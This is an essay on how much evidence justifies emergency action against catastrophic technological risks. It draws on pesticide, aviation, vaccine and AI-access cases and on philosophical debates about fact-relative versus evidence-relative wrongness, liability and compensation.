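# How much evidence justifies emergency action against catastrophic technological risks

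## What emergency action is and what an evidence threshold must settle

An emergency action against a technological risk is a measure that an authority takes quickly, outside ordinary rules or procedures, to stop a grave threat. It is harmful or intrusive enough to need special justification. Examples include grounding a fleet of aircraft, pulling a product off the market overnight, and ordering a laboratory to halt an experiment. Authorities often have to decide on such measures before anyone knows whether the danger is real. The evidence threshold is the least evidence of a threat that makes a given emergency action permissible. The threshold for making the action obligatory may be higher.

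The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used both ordinary regulation and emergency action on the weedkiller DCPA. In 2013, as part of a routine review, it ordered the only manufacturer to supply studies of DCPA's effects on the thyroid. This was ordinary regulation, which followed a standing procedure, let the company demand a hearing before losing its licence, and allowed sales to continue in the meantime. When the key study arrived, it showed hormone changes in rat fetuses at a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day. The EPA estimated that some people handling the product took in as much as 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. Cancelling the licence in the usual way would have meant at least 18 months of hearings, so in August 2024 the agency suspended every DCPA product immediately, without a hearing (Federal Register, 2024). It was the agency's first emergency action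 of this type in almost 40 years, according to the EPA (2024).

The pesticide statute does not define "emergency". A US court ruled that the EPA may suspend a product immediately if serious harm is substantially likely during the three or four months that a suspension hearing would take. On that reading, an emergency is a situation in which serious harm is substantially likely to occur before the ordinary procedure can finish.

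Long-term prevention differs from both, because it starts before any particular threat has appeared. After a flu scare in 1976 the United States set up a nationwide disease surveillance system, as Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, recount. Surveillance of this kind stops nobody from doing business, so its supporters need little evidence that any given outbreak is coming. (How leaders persuade people that a danger belongs in the emergency category at all is the subject of securitisation theory.)

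### Three quantities in one question

The question "How much evidence?" combines three separate questions: how probable the harm is, how good the evidence for that probability is, and how bad the harm would be.

People who make these decisions tend to consider the three separately. In pesticide cases, US courts have told the EPA to weigh the seriousness of the harm, its probability, how soon it would come, the pesticide's benefits and, as a separate item, the nature and extent of the information available. During the 1976 flu scare, White House budget officials raised much the same questions in a briefing paper for President Ford. They asked how likely the virus was to return, how serious an epidemic would be, and whether scientists fully agreed with the proposed response. Agreement is only a rough proxy for good evidence, though. The experts Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate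 the country, but much of their case rested on loose theories that flu epidemics recur every eleven years, or every sixty or seventy.

Two similarly low probabilities can deserve very different amounts of trust. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) starts from about 100,000 commercial flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, and gets roughly one accident per 10 million flights. The inputs are crude, but anyone can check the result, because airlines fly tens of millions of times a year and crashes don't go unnoticed. By contrast, NASA's managers put the risk of losing a Space Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, while the agency's own engineers thought it was about 1 in 100. There was no long run of launches to check either estimate against, and because they differed by a factor of a thousand, at least one must have been a guess.

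Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters when the estimate is tiny. An expert who calculates a probability of catastrophe is really giving the probability *if the argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed is only an assumption. For the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers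 would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that top journals get. They regard retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws.

The real case behind their paper was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that physicists had published no odds for this, though one of them mentioned a figure of less than 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> in a talk. Using that number in the formula instead of one in a billion, with the other two numbers unchanged, still gives an answer of about one in a million. Once the estimate is low enough, lowering it further does not make the formula's answer any safer. The correction matters less as the estimate grows, and for a risk of 10% it makes almost no difference.

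The probability of a harm is easily confused with the quality of the evidence for it. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* has a useful table that grades strengths of evidence by percentage, with examples of what each grade can justify. It puts household fire insurance in the weakest grade, 1 to 10%, even though insurers' excellent records of house fires provide strong evidence that the chance of a fire is low.

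Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That seems right, but it leaves open how good the evidence for the probability has to be. It also leaves open what "not ignoring" a risk requires, which could be anything from commissioning a study to shutting down an industry.

### False alarms and missed catastrophes

An authority with incomplete evidence can raise a false alarm by taking emergency action against a threat that is not real, or miss a catastrophe by failing to act in time against a real one.

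The 1976 US flu vaccination programme was a false alarm, because the expected epidemic never came. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey had fallen ill and one had died, of a virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the entire population, and about 40 million people got the vaccine. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was more common among people who had been vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and what was at stake. Whether it was wrong depends on whether one judges it by the facts (the fact-relative standard) or by the evidence available at the time (the evidence-relative standard).

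The 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger* came from the opposite error, failing to act on a warning. The day before launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals argued for hours that the cold made flying too dangerous. Managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. The disaster was small compared with the risks at issue here, but decision-makers could make the same kind of error with those risks.

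If the evidence stays the same, lowering the threshold for action means fewer missed catastrophes but more false alarms. A regulator might receive 100 warnings, five of them real, and rank them by how convincing they look. Acting on the top ten might catch three real threats and miss two, with seven false alarms. Acting on the top forty, with the same evidence, might catch all five, with 35 false alarms. Only better evidence, which would move the real threats up the ranking, reduces both errors together.

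Institutions have good reasons to require different amounts of evidence before they act. In a comparison Price borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing a heart attack is so bad, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and accepted only four as such: the flu programme, US warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra maize planting against a crop disease that did little damage. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The count does undercut the usual lists of scares, but it doesn't establish that broader conclusion. In another third of the cases the science was still unsettled, and their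 definition doesn't count a case as a false alarm until scientists have high confidence that there was no harm. Most of the cases also concern ordinary regulation, in which agencies usually wait for a fair amount of evidence, so the low rate of false alarms doesn't show how common they would be if agencies acted on less.

Emergency action may also do harm that isn't visible in any single case. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that worry about catastrophic AI risk could make emergency powers normal before any emergency occurs.

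### Why catastrophic technologies are a hard case

Most safety rules come from counting failures. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, less than five months apart, had killed 346 people. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA's grounding order, was based on "some similarities" between the accidents and the possibility of a shared cause. The FAA then reviewed the aircraft's safety for 20 months before letting it fly again. It could act on thin evidence and investigate at length afterward because society survived the first two failures and could study them.

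A new technology that might kill millions has no such record from which to calculate a failure rate, and its first failure may be so large that nobody gets to apply the lesson. A regulator who waits for the equivalent of a second crash has set a threshold that the worst risks can't meet until it is too late to act.

The company that a regulator wants to stop may also control the evidence. The EPA demanded the DCPA studies in 2013 and received the decisive one in August 2022, after it had moved to suspend the manufacturer's licence for failing to supply the data. According to the European Environment Agency, the makers of leaded petrol held a virtual monopoly on research into their own product from 1925 until the 1970s. If the authorities may act only on strong evidence, a company that controls the evidence has an incentive not to investigate whether its product is harmful.

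Governments can also withhold the evidence behind an emergency order. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed that the government had learned of a way round one model's safeguards, and it thought the finding too minor to justify a recall. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that a Pentagon official defended the order on national security grounds. An outsider with only these two accounts cannot tell whether the evidence met any threshold.

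A "wait and see" policy depends on the remedy still working later. In 1976 one adviser suggested making the flu vaccine and stockpiling it until the signs were clearer. The head of the US Center for Disease Control rejected this because distribution would take too long, as it had in the 1957 pandemic, when doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the massive outbreaks began. Some experiments allow even less time. Leaving a collider switched off removes any risk from it completely, but that option is gone once it has run.

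### What an authority may do and what it must do

Emergency action has two evidence thresholds, one above which an authority is permitted to act and another above which it is obliged to. The second cannot be lower than the first, since nobody can have a duty to do what they have no right to do. If it is higher, both acting and holding back are defensible when the evidence falls between the two. People who think that one must always choose the option with the best expected outcome will deny that there is any such range, except when the options are exactly tied.

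Statutes often show whether they permit or require action with a single verb. The EPA *may* issue an emergency suspension. Under a bipartisan US bill from July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security *may* order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Under the European Union's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms, member states *shall* ensure that "all appropriate measures" are taken to avoid harm.

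Many arguments about emergencies confuse the threshold at which evidence permits action with the threshold at which it requires action. In the days after the second 737 MAX crash, regulators in dozens of countries grounded the aircraft while the US regulator, the FAA, was still reaffirming its safety, as Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reported. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, citing new information from the wreckage and refined satellite data. If the evidence before that day permitted grounding but did not require it, both the FAA and the other regulators acted properly. A critic of the FAA has to show that waiting was unreasonable, not just that grounding was reasonable.

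### The halt case

An invented example makes it possible to compare different answers on the same numbers.

A facility is about to start a new process. Experts estimate a 0.5% chance that it will cause a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. The government can order a one-year halt. The halt would do as much harm as 10,000 deaths, whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, the halt would have an 80% chance of preventing the catastrophe.

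| | The danger is real (0.5%) | The danger is not real (99.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| **The process starts** | 10 million deaths: a missed catastrophe | No loss |
| **The government halts it** | A cost of 10,000 lives; the halt prevents the catastrophe in 80% of these cases and fails in 20% | A cost of 10,000 lives: a false alarm |

These figures are enough to work out a break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe at which halting and starting have equal expected cost. They don't show how the experts arrived at 0.5%, which might have come from years of tests on similar processes or from a show of hands. Unlike an estimate of one in a billion, it could easily be too high as well as too low. The facility's owners might also know something that the experts do not. The figures don't settle who bears the cost of the halt, or whether those people have done anything to deserve it. The government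 has to decide before the process starts, and its decision raises two questions: whether it may order the halt, and whether it must.

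## Judging a threat by the facts or by the evidence

Suppose the government orders the halt and the process later turns out to have been harmless. The halt has done serious harm and prevented nothing. Some people will call the order wrong for that reason. Others will reply that the government did the right thing with the evidence it had. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people often disagree needlessly about such cases because the word "wrong" has several senses. In *On What Matters* (2011) he defined three of them, all built on the ordinary sense that people use when everyone knows the facts:

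- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be ordinarily wrong for someone who knew every morally relevant fact.
- It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be ordinarily wrong supposing that the agent's beliefs about those facts were true.
- It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be ordinarily wrong supposing that the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and that this was true.

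An article in The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates the differences with two cases. In the first, a man takes a sweet from a baby for his own amusement, not knowing that it contains a deadly poison. His act was wrong judged by his beliefs but not by the facts, since it saved the child's life. In the second, a kinder man notices a label warning that the sweet is poisonous to infants, but fails to draw the obvious conclusion and lets the baby keep it. He did wrong judged by the evidence or the facts, but not by his beliefs.

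If a thousand governments each faced the halt case with the same evidence and all ordered the halt, about 995 would stop something harmless. The other five would face a real danger, and in one of those five the halt would fail. Judged by the facts, 996 of the thousand halts would be wrong. But all the governments would have done the same thing for the same reasons, so judged by the evidence, either all of them acted rightly or none did. Whether they acted rightly depends on how the costs and probabilities compare.

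Judging the governments by their beliefs gives stranger results. By that standard, a minister who is certain, because of a dream, that the process will end the world is right to halt it, and a minister who thinks experts are always wrong is right to let it run. Officials' beliefs matter in deciding whom to blame, but as a rule for emergency powers, the belief-relative standard would allow an official who was convinced enough to do anything.

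A long record of false alarms doesn't by itself show that a policy is bad. Governments that never halted anything would be right on the facts in 996 of every 1,000 cases, but in each of the other four, a halt would have saved 10 million lives. If a parliament dismissed every minister whose halt proved needless, ministers would soon stop ordering halts.

### The miners and the partial halt

*A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* (Kiesewetter, 2012) describes Parfit's best-known case for separating the facts from the evidence. Floodwater is rising in a mine, and 100 miners are trapped together in one of two shafts. The rescuers don't know which, and each shaft is equally likely. They can flood shaft A, shaft B, or both.

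| | The miners are in A | The miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Flood A** | 0 saved | 100 saved |
| **Flood B** | 100 saved | 0 saved |
| **Flood both** | 90 saved | 90 saved |

Wherever the miners are, flooding the empty shaft would save ten more of them than flooding both, so the rescuers know in advance that flooding both is only second best on the facts. They should still flood both, because that saves 90 miners, while flooding just one shaft would save 50 on average and has an even chance of killing them all.

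Frank Jackson, an Australian philosopher, had made the same point in 1991 with a medical case. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for her patient John's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure John and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which. She should prescribe drug A, though she knows one of the others would be better.

A government considering a halt may have an option like this. Suppose that it could let the facility run for a year at a tenth of the planned size, and that this cap would do as much harm as 1,000 deaths. Where a full halt would have prevented the catastrophe, the cap would reduce the deaths from 10 million to 1 million. Where a full halt would have failed, the cap would fail too. The table gives the total losses in lives:

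| | Harmless (99.5%) | Dangerous, and a halt would work (0.4%) | Dangerous, and a halt would fail (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start at full size** | 0 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| **Cap the size** | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 10,001,000 |
| **Halt completely** | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,010,000 |

Officials know before they choose that the cap is not the best choice in any column. But it has the fewest expected deaths of the three options, at 15,000 against 20,000 for the full halt and 50,000 for starting, so a half measure can be the only sensible choice given the evidence. People who object that a dangerous process should be banned and a safe one left alone are applying the fact-relative standard, under which half measures always look confused.

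Kiesewetter points out that the miners case also reveals a flaw in Parfit's definition. The evidence gives the rescuers decisive reason to believe that the men are in one of the two shafts, with equal chances. That belief is true, but the fact-relative standard would still forbid the rescuers to flood both shafts, so supposing their beliefs true doesn't lead to the answer Parfit wanted. The flaw would be more serious in the halt case, where the evidence strongly supports the belief that the process is harmless. A government that treated this belief as true would never act on an unlikely danger, however large. An evidence-relative standard for catastrophic risks has to identify the best action given the *probabilities* that the evidence supports.

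### Can only the evidence guide a decision?

Parfit kept all three senses of "wrong", but he held that people who are deciding what to do can ignore the fact-relative one. Some philosophers go further. They deny that the fact-relative standard determines what anyone ought to do, because nobody can follow it. Michael Zimmerman, who had once defended a fact-relative view of obligation himself, changed his mind and built an argument on Jackson's drug case:

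1. A conscientious doctor doesn't do what she is sure is wrong.
2. If the facts determine what is wrong, Jill is sure that prescribing drug A is wrong, because she knows that one of the other drugs would cure John.
3. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position prescribes drug A.
4. So the facts alone don't determine what is wrong.

Helen Frowe, a British philosopher who works on the ethics of self-defence and war, argued in 2010 from the position of someone who seems to be under attack:

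1. An account of permissible self-defence has to be able to tell a person what she may do before she does it.
2. At that point she has only appearances to go on.
3. A fact-relative account lets her use force against a real attacker and forbids it against someone who only looks like one, even when she can't tell them apart.
4. If her permission depends on a difference that she can't detect, she can't know what she may do.
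5. So a fact-relative account can't guide her, and we should reject it.

Defenders of the fact-relative standard, usually called objectivists, have several replies. Peter Graham (2010) rejects the premise that a conscientious doctor never does what she is sure is wrong, because some wrongs are much worse than others. Jill would rather commit a small wrong for certain, by leaving John with a milder rash, than take an even chance of committing the grave wrong of killing him. On this view, she can conscientiously prescribe drug A while knowing that it is the wrong choice. Graham's position is consistent, but he concedes a lot in practice, because Jill still chooses by weighing the possible wrongs according to her evidence, even though the facts determine how bad each would be. A government deciding how much evidence justifies a halt would still need an evidence-relative rule.

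The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended judging by the facts by appealing to advice. When people asked her what they ought to do, she thought she had to find out the facts, and not only what they believed. The same seems true of expert advice, since a minister who asks scientists about the process wants to know whether it is dangerous, not what ministers currently believe. But this doesn't count against the evidence-relative standard, because good advice is new evidence. Until a geologist tells the rescuers that the miners are in shaft A, they should flood both shafts, and once she does, they should flood shaft B. Thomson's point explains why it is worth looking for evidence.

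The fullest reply to Frowe comes from Steinhoff (2013), in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"*. He would keep the factual rule and excuse people who make reasonable mistakes. He argues that people can follow a rule that refers to facts even when they could be wrong about the facts. A recipe calls for three cups of flour, not three cups of what appears to be flour, and cooks can follow it even though someone could have put something else in the jar. Medical teachers likewise tell students which drug to inject, not to inject whatever seems to be the right drug. Most criminal codes and the laws of war also refer to facts. If people have only appearances to go on, then permission to shoot an attacker and permission to shoot an apparent attacker will lead to the same behaviour.

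Steinhoff adds that a factual rule gives better guidance to third parties. Suppose a police officer knows that the apparent attacker is harmless. Under a factual rule, killing him is forbidden and the officer should step in, but under Frowe's rule the killing may be permissible and the officer should perhaps stand aside. Steinhoff also criticizes Frowe's own account, which permits force only on a *reasonable* belief. A frightened person can be wrong about whether her belief is reasonable, so her permission still depends on something she may be unable to tell.

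Much of this is persuasive for honest mistakes. In *Perspectivism and Rights* (2025), Bruno describes a host who puts sugar in a guest's tea at the guest's request. Neither of them knows that someone has poisoned the sugar. The host would do the same thing under a factual rule as under an evidence-based one. The two sides disagree only about whether he did something wrong but is fully excused, or did nothing wrong.

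Emergency decisions about unlikely catastrophes differ from following a recipe because officials know they don't know which processes are dangerous. Similarly, rescuers who don't know which shaft is empty can't use an instruction to flood the empty one. A government that followed the rule "halt dangerous processes" as a cook follows a recipe would halt the processes that seemed dangerous and leave the rest alone. It would therefore allow a process with a 0.5% chance of killing 10 million people, because that process is almost certainly safe. The government needs a rule that mentions probabilities, so Steinhoff's reply doesn't help in the halt case, and the argument from guidance succeeds there even if it fails for recipes.

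Evidence-relative rules can still be hard to follow. Fred Feldman, writing about Jackson's drug case, argues that switching to expected results doesn't help utilitarians who worry that nobody can work out which act would have the best results. A doctor who can't tell which drug is best will seldom have a full list of the possible outcomes with a reliable probability for each. But an evidence-relative standard at least requires something that officials could in principle have, and they can get better at meeting it by gathering more evidence.

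Parfit held that reasons for action come from the facts, whether or not anyone knows them. Kiesewetter objects that this is inconsistent with Parfit's advice to decide on the evidence. If only the facts give reasons, the rescuers have decisive reason to flood the empty shaft, and Parfit can't explain why it matters that they flood both instead. Kiesewetter proposes rejecting the idea that decisive reasons can lie beyond the agent's evidence. This seems the better view for public decisions, because it would be odd to tell a government that it ought to order a halt but had no good reason to do so.

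### Whose evidence counts

The phrase "the available evidence" is ambiguous. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes between the evidence that is available, the evidence available to the agent, what the agent knows, and what *we* know even if she doesn't. In an emergency, these can support different decisions. A minister may have read a two-page summary, while her scientific advisers have the full data and the facility's owners have test results they haven't shown anyone.

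Counting only the evidence the decision-maker has fits the argument from guidance well, since she can't act on a memo that never reached her. But it also gives people a reason not to ask for more. Under this standard, the managers who overruled the *Challenger* engineers would have had a better defence if they had refused to hear them.

Counting everything that the experts know avoids this problem, but a minister could then be blamed for a warning that her advisers withheld. The government as a whole failed in that case, although she may have done nothing wrong herself. It makes more sense to apply the expert standard to the institution, which can organise itself so that warnings reach ministers, and to judge the minister by how she used what she was told.

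A third possibility is to judge a threat by the evidence people had together with the evidence that a proper inquiry would have found. In *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, Spafford (2025) uses a test of this kind for blame. People act blamelessly if their action looks permissible both on the evidence they have and on the available evidence that they should have gathered. In one of Spafford's examples, a computer glitch produces an email that gives the recipient permission to do something that leaves the sender worse off. The recipient could telephone to check, but trusting an ordinary message from the right address isn't negligent.

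In *Mortal Mistakes*, Christie (2022) describes a case in which a runaway trolley is heading towards five people. Albert can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill Betty. If he looked carefully down the main track, he would see an obstacle that will stop the trolley before it reaches the five. He diverts the trolley without looking and kills Betty unnecessarily. Albert should have checked, because looking would have taken only a moment and a life depended on it.

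How much to investigate before acting depends on the time available and the stakes. Frowe argues that self-defence is too urgent for high standards of evidence. Steinhoff replies that the stakes raise the standard as well as lowering it, because a person killed by mistake is innocent. Both points apply to halting a technological process. A government can't carry out a two-year study of a process that starts in a few days, but if it had two years' notice, it can't use the lack of time at the end as an excuse for not investigating earlier. So the relevant evidence is what a competent inquiry could have found between the first serious warning and the last moment at which a halt would still work.

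This standard also deals with most cases of wilful ignorance, in which people avoid finding something out so that they can't be blamed for knowing it. A firm that skips an obvious safety test can't defend going ahead by saying it had no evidence of danger. The same applies to a government that wants a halt and avoids a quick test that might show the process to be safe.

The regulator has a harder decision when a firm refuses to test, because it can't base an order on the results of a study that nobody did. The refusal is some evidence of danger, but often weak evidence, since firms also refuse because tests are expensive or reveal trade secrets. It is a stronger reason for a temporary order that lasts until the firm supplies the results.

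People can also act from bad motives when the evidence justifies what they do. In another of Christie's cases, Albert hates Betty and diverts the trolley to kill her, ignoring signs that this will save five people. The signs are misleading, and the five were never in danger. Given the evidence, his act is still permissible, though he is plainly to blame for it. Similarly, a ministry might shut a laboratory to help a competitor when there happened to be good evidence that the laboratory was dangerous. The halt would be permissible and the officials would deserve punishment. An evidence threshold limits which measures a government may take, but other safeguards are needed against bad motives.

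If the decision-maker's evidence is what counts, the US government's undisclosed evidence may still have justified its June 2026 order to Anthropic. But officials can be wrong about how good their evidence is, just as Steinhoff's frightened defender can be wrong about whether her belief is reasonable. If the only people who see the evidence are those who want to act on it, an evidence-relative standard works in practice like a belief-relative one. To prevent this, someone independent of the decision, such as a judge with a security clearance, must see the evidence and have the power to reject it, even if it is never published.

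### Threats that are only apparent

The political scientist Rita Floyd uses the evidence-relative standard in her account of when leaders may declare an emergency, and some legal rules also judge a peril by how it looked at the time. Philosophers have worked out the consequences of this standard most thoroughly in the ethics of self-defence. There, the equivalent of a false alarm is using force against an "apparent threat", someone who seems about to do harm but would not have done any.

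In one of Frowe's examples, an actor rehearsing a gangster play points a replica gun towards a passer-by he hasn't noticed and says his line, "I'm going to kill you." Frowe thinks the passer-by is permitted to kill him. The victim does even less to cause his own misfortune in a case from the American philosopher Jeff McMahan, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) also discusses. A homeowner has heard on the news that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's identical twin, who doesn't know about the escape, has car trouble near her house and rings the bell to ask to use her telephone. She mistakes him for his brother and aims her shotgun at him.

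Objectivists say that shooting the actor or the twin is wrong but excused, while their opponents say it is permissible. Each side has claimed that most people agree with it. Olsen, García Olier and Willemsen (2025) tested these claims in three preregistered experiments, reported in *The Folk Ethics of Self-Defense*. Participants read about a man who points a gun at another man and makes clear that he intends to kill him. The threatened man kills the gunman first. In one version the gun is loaded, and in the other it is unloaded but the defender has good reason to think it is loaded. Participants rated how permissible the killing was, from 1 (clearly impermissible) to 9 (clearly permissible).

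| Design | Participants | Mean, genuine threat | Mean, apparent threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abstract story; each person read one version | 202 | 7.73 | 7.28 |
| Three detailed stories; each person read one version of one story | 331 | 7.64 | 7.43 |
| The same three stories; each person read both versions of one story | 350 | 8.07 | 7.46 |

All six means are far above the midpoint of 5, so most participants thought that killing an apparent attacker was permissible, though they rated it slightly lower than killing a real one. The difference was statistically significant with the abstract story and when people compared both versions side by side, but not when each person read only one detailed version.

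An objectivist might suspect that participants called the killing permissible when they meant only that the defender wasn't to blame. Olsen and colleagues asked about blame separately for this reason, and participants' comments in a pilot study showed no sign that they confused the two. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because ordinary people may not distinguish permission from excuse as philosophers do. Even if participants did think that killing an apparent threat is permissible, the survey doesn't show that they are right.

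The more serious limit on applying these findings to emergency action is that the threat in the stories looks nearly certain. An armed man announces that he is about to kill someone. In the first two experiments, participants rated how reasonable it was for the defender to think that his life was in danger, and the average ratings ranged from 8.36 to 8.66 out of 9. The researchers did not ask participants whether they would shoot someone who had a 0.5% chance of being a killer.

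The man with the gun has also brought the danger on himself, even when the gun is empty. Olsen and colleagues suggest, but haven't run, a further test in which a woman with a violent stalker sees a stranger running towards her in a forest at night and shoots him. Almost every philosophical theory of self-defence except Frowe's treats such a killing as wrong but blameless. A careful laboratory that happens to alarm the authorities is much more like the stranger than the man with the gun.

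### Permission to act and the target's liability

Even if the homeowner may shoot, the twin could still have a complaint. In this literature, a person is liable to a harm if he has lost his right not to suffer it, so the harm doesn't wrong him. Christie lists four usual consequences of liability: harming the person is much easier to justify, he may not fight back, other people may help to harm him in defence of the victim, and nobody owes him compensation afterwards.

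Harming someone can be justified even when that person is not liable to be harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts liability with a lesser-evil justification, as when an engineer diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and kills one workman. The workman has done nothing to lose his rights, but the engineer may override them because the harm prevented is much greater than the harm done. A small net benefit would not be enough.

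Bas van der Vossen, a political philosopher, defends an evidence-relative view, on which liability depends on the evidence rather than the facts. He supports it with a version of Jackson's drug case. He argues that defenders have to choose their "morally best bet", and that treating someone as liable can be part of that bet if they justifiably believe that person is about to violate someone's rights. On this view the homeowner doesn't wrong the twin. The view also avoids an alarming consequence of the fact-relative view. If the twin has kept his rights, the homeowner is threatening an innocent person, and several leading theories allow the twin to kill her to save himself. She could be killed for acting on her evidence, and perhaps for doing her duty, if she had children in the house.

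*The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution* (Strawser 2023) also ties liability to evidence, but to the evidence of the person who poses the threat. People are liable only if what they did was wrong given their own evidence. The two views conflict if a laboratory has excellent grounds for thinking that its process is safe, while the government, which has different information, justifiably believes that it isn't. Van der Vossen's principle then supports treating the laboratory as liable, whereas Strawser's view implies that it isn't liable, even if the process really is dangerous.

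Rivera-López and Venezia (2024), in *Against the Evidence-Relative View of Liability to Defensive Harm*, reject van der Vossen's view and argue that liability depends on the facts. They leave open whether permission should depend on the evidence, at least in some contexts. If it does, someone can be permitted to harm a person who still has a right not to be harmed. Frowe holds that permission depends on the evidence and liability on the facts.

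The case for fact-relative liability rests on what rights are for. A right does little to protect its owner if it disappears whenever somebody else receives misleading information. Spafford observes that on any plausible theory people forfeit rights by something they do or by some change in themselves. The twin's only relevant act was to ring a doorbell, and it is hard to believe that this lost him his right to life. Bruno, who otherwise thinks that what people ought to do depends on their evidence, agrees that judgements about rights depend more heavily on the facts. Zimmerman has tried to avoid the conflict by making rights depend on the evidence of whoever has to respect them. That is consistent, but a person could then lose the protection of a right even though nothing about him had changed.

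The dispute makes little difference in the halt case. A government that halts the facility at a 0.5% chance of danger believes that the facility is almost certainly harmless. So even under van der Vossen's principle, it has no ground for treating the owners as liable and has to justify the halt as the lesser evil. The choice between the two views of liability makes a practical difference only when the evidence shows that a threat is probable.

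The owners might still be liable if exposing people to a risk wrongs them even when no harm follows. McMahan holds something close to this about driving. In his view, a careful driver who loses control of her car through bad luck is liable to defensive force, because she chose an activity she knew was risky and it is fairer for her to be harmed than the pedestrian. But she is liable because her car is in fact about to hit someone, whereas the owners' process was harmless. Holding the owners liable would require a right against risk itself, and that right would have to be narrow enough that careful drivers aren't liable whenever they drive.

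### What the authorities owe a harmless firm

If liability depends on the facts, a firm that is halted on good evidence but turns out to be harmless never lost its rights. The government may have acted permissibly, but it still overrode those rights.

A lesser-evil justification requires the harm prevented to be substantially greater than the harm done, so a halt whose expected benefits only just exceed its harms would not qualify. The size of the gap required depends on which rights are at stake. Rivera-López and Venezia note that whether someone may infringe a right depends largely on how stringent it is, and a firm's right to run its equipment this year is much weaker than a person's right to life. A government therefore needs a smaller gap to justify closing a plant for a month than to justify a measure that will predictably kill patients who depend on the plant's products.

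The firm's right to resist is more limited than the twin's. Some philosophers think that people may fight back against a justified harm to which they are not liable, and others deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of homeowners whose houses the state demolishes to build a road. They are entitled to compensation, but it doesn't follow that they may stop the bulldozers by force. Similarly, a halted firm can challenge the order in court and demand the reasons for it, but it can't keep the process running in secret.

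Compensation is more controversial. The standard example, from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. She acts permissibly, and most people think that she should still pay for the window. Spafford argues against any general duty of this kind, on the ground that three plausible claims can't all be true:

1. Someone who harms an innocent person because of misleading evidence, as the homeowner does, wrongs that person.
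2. Anyone who wrongs another person must personally compensate them for at least some of the cost.
3. It is unfair to make people pay for a mistake when they were careful and did nothing blameworthy.

Spafford gives up the duty to compensate. Thomson had already exempted blameless infringements from it, though Spafford objects that she gave no principled reason for doing so.

This argument has less force against a government. It depends on the unfairness of making one careful person bear the whole cost of bad luck, but a government can spread the cost over all the taxpayers the halt was meant to protect. If the government pays nothing, the firm bears the whole cost, though it was just as unlucky and blameless. The government also resembles the hiker more than the homeowner. The homeowner did not know she was harming an innocent man, whereas a government that orders a halt at 0.5% knows it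 is almost certainly imposing a loss on people who threaten nobody.

Bruno adds that someone whose right has been infringed may be entitled to an explanation, either with money or instead of it. If so, a firm that was ordered to stop work has a claim to hear the evidence once secrecy is no longer necessary, even if a court has already found the order lawful.

Harmless firms that made themselves look dangerous have a weaker claim to compensation. A prankster who points a realistic toy gun at a stranger and shouts "Time to die!" can hardly complain if the stranger hits him. Some philosophers conclude that he is liable to be harmed, meaning that he has lost his right against it, even though he threatens nobody. Clark (2025), in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, separates the right not to be harmed from the benefits that usually come with it, such as standing to complain and a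 claim to compensation, so that a person can lose the benefits but keep the right. Clark's distinction fits a harmless firm that hid its safety records or exaggerated what its process could do. The government should still not harm the firm needlessly, but it need not pay for losses the firm brought on itself.

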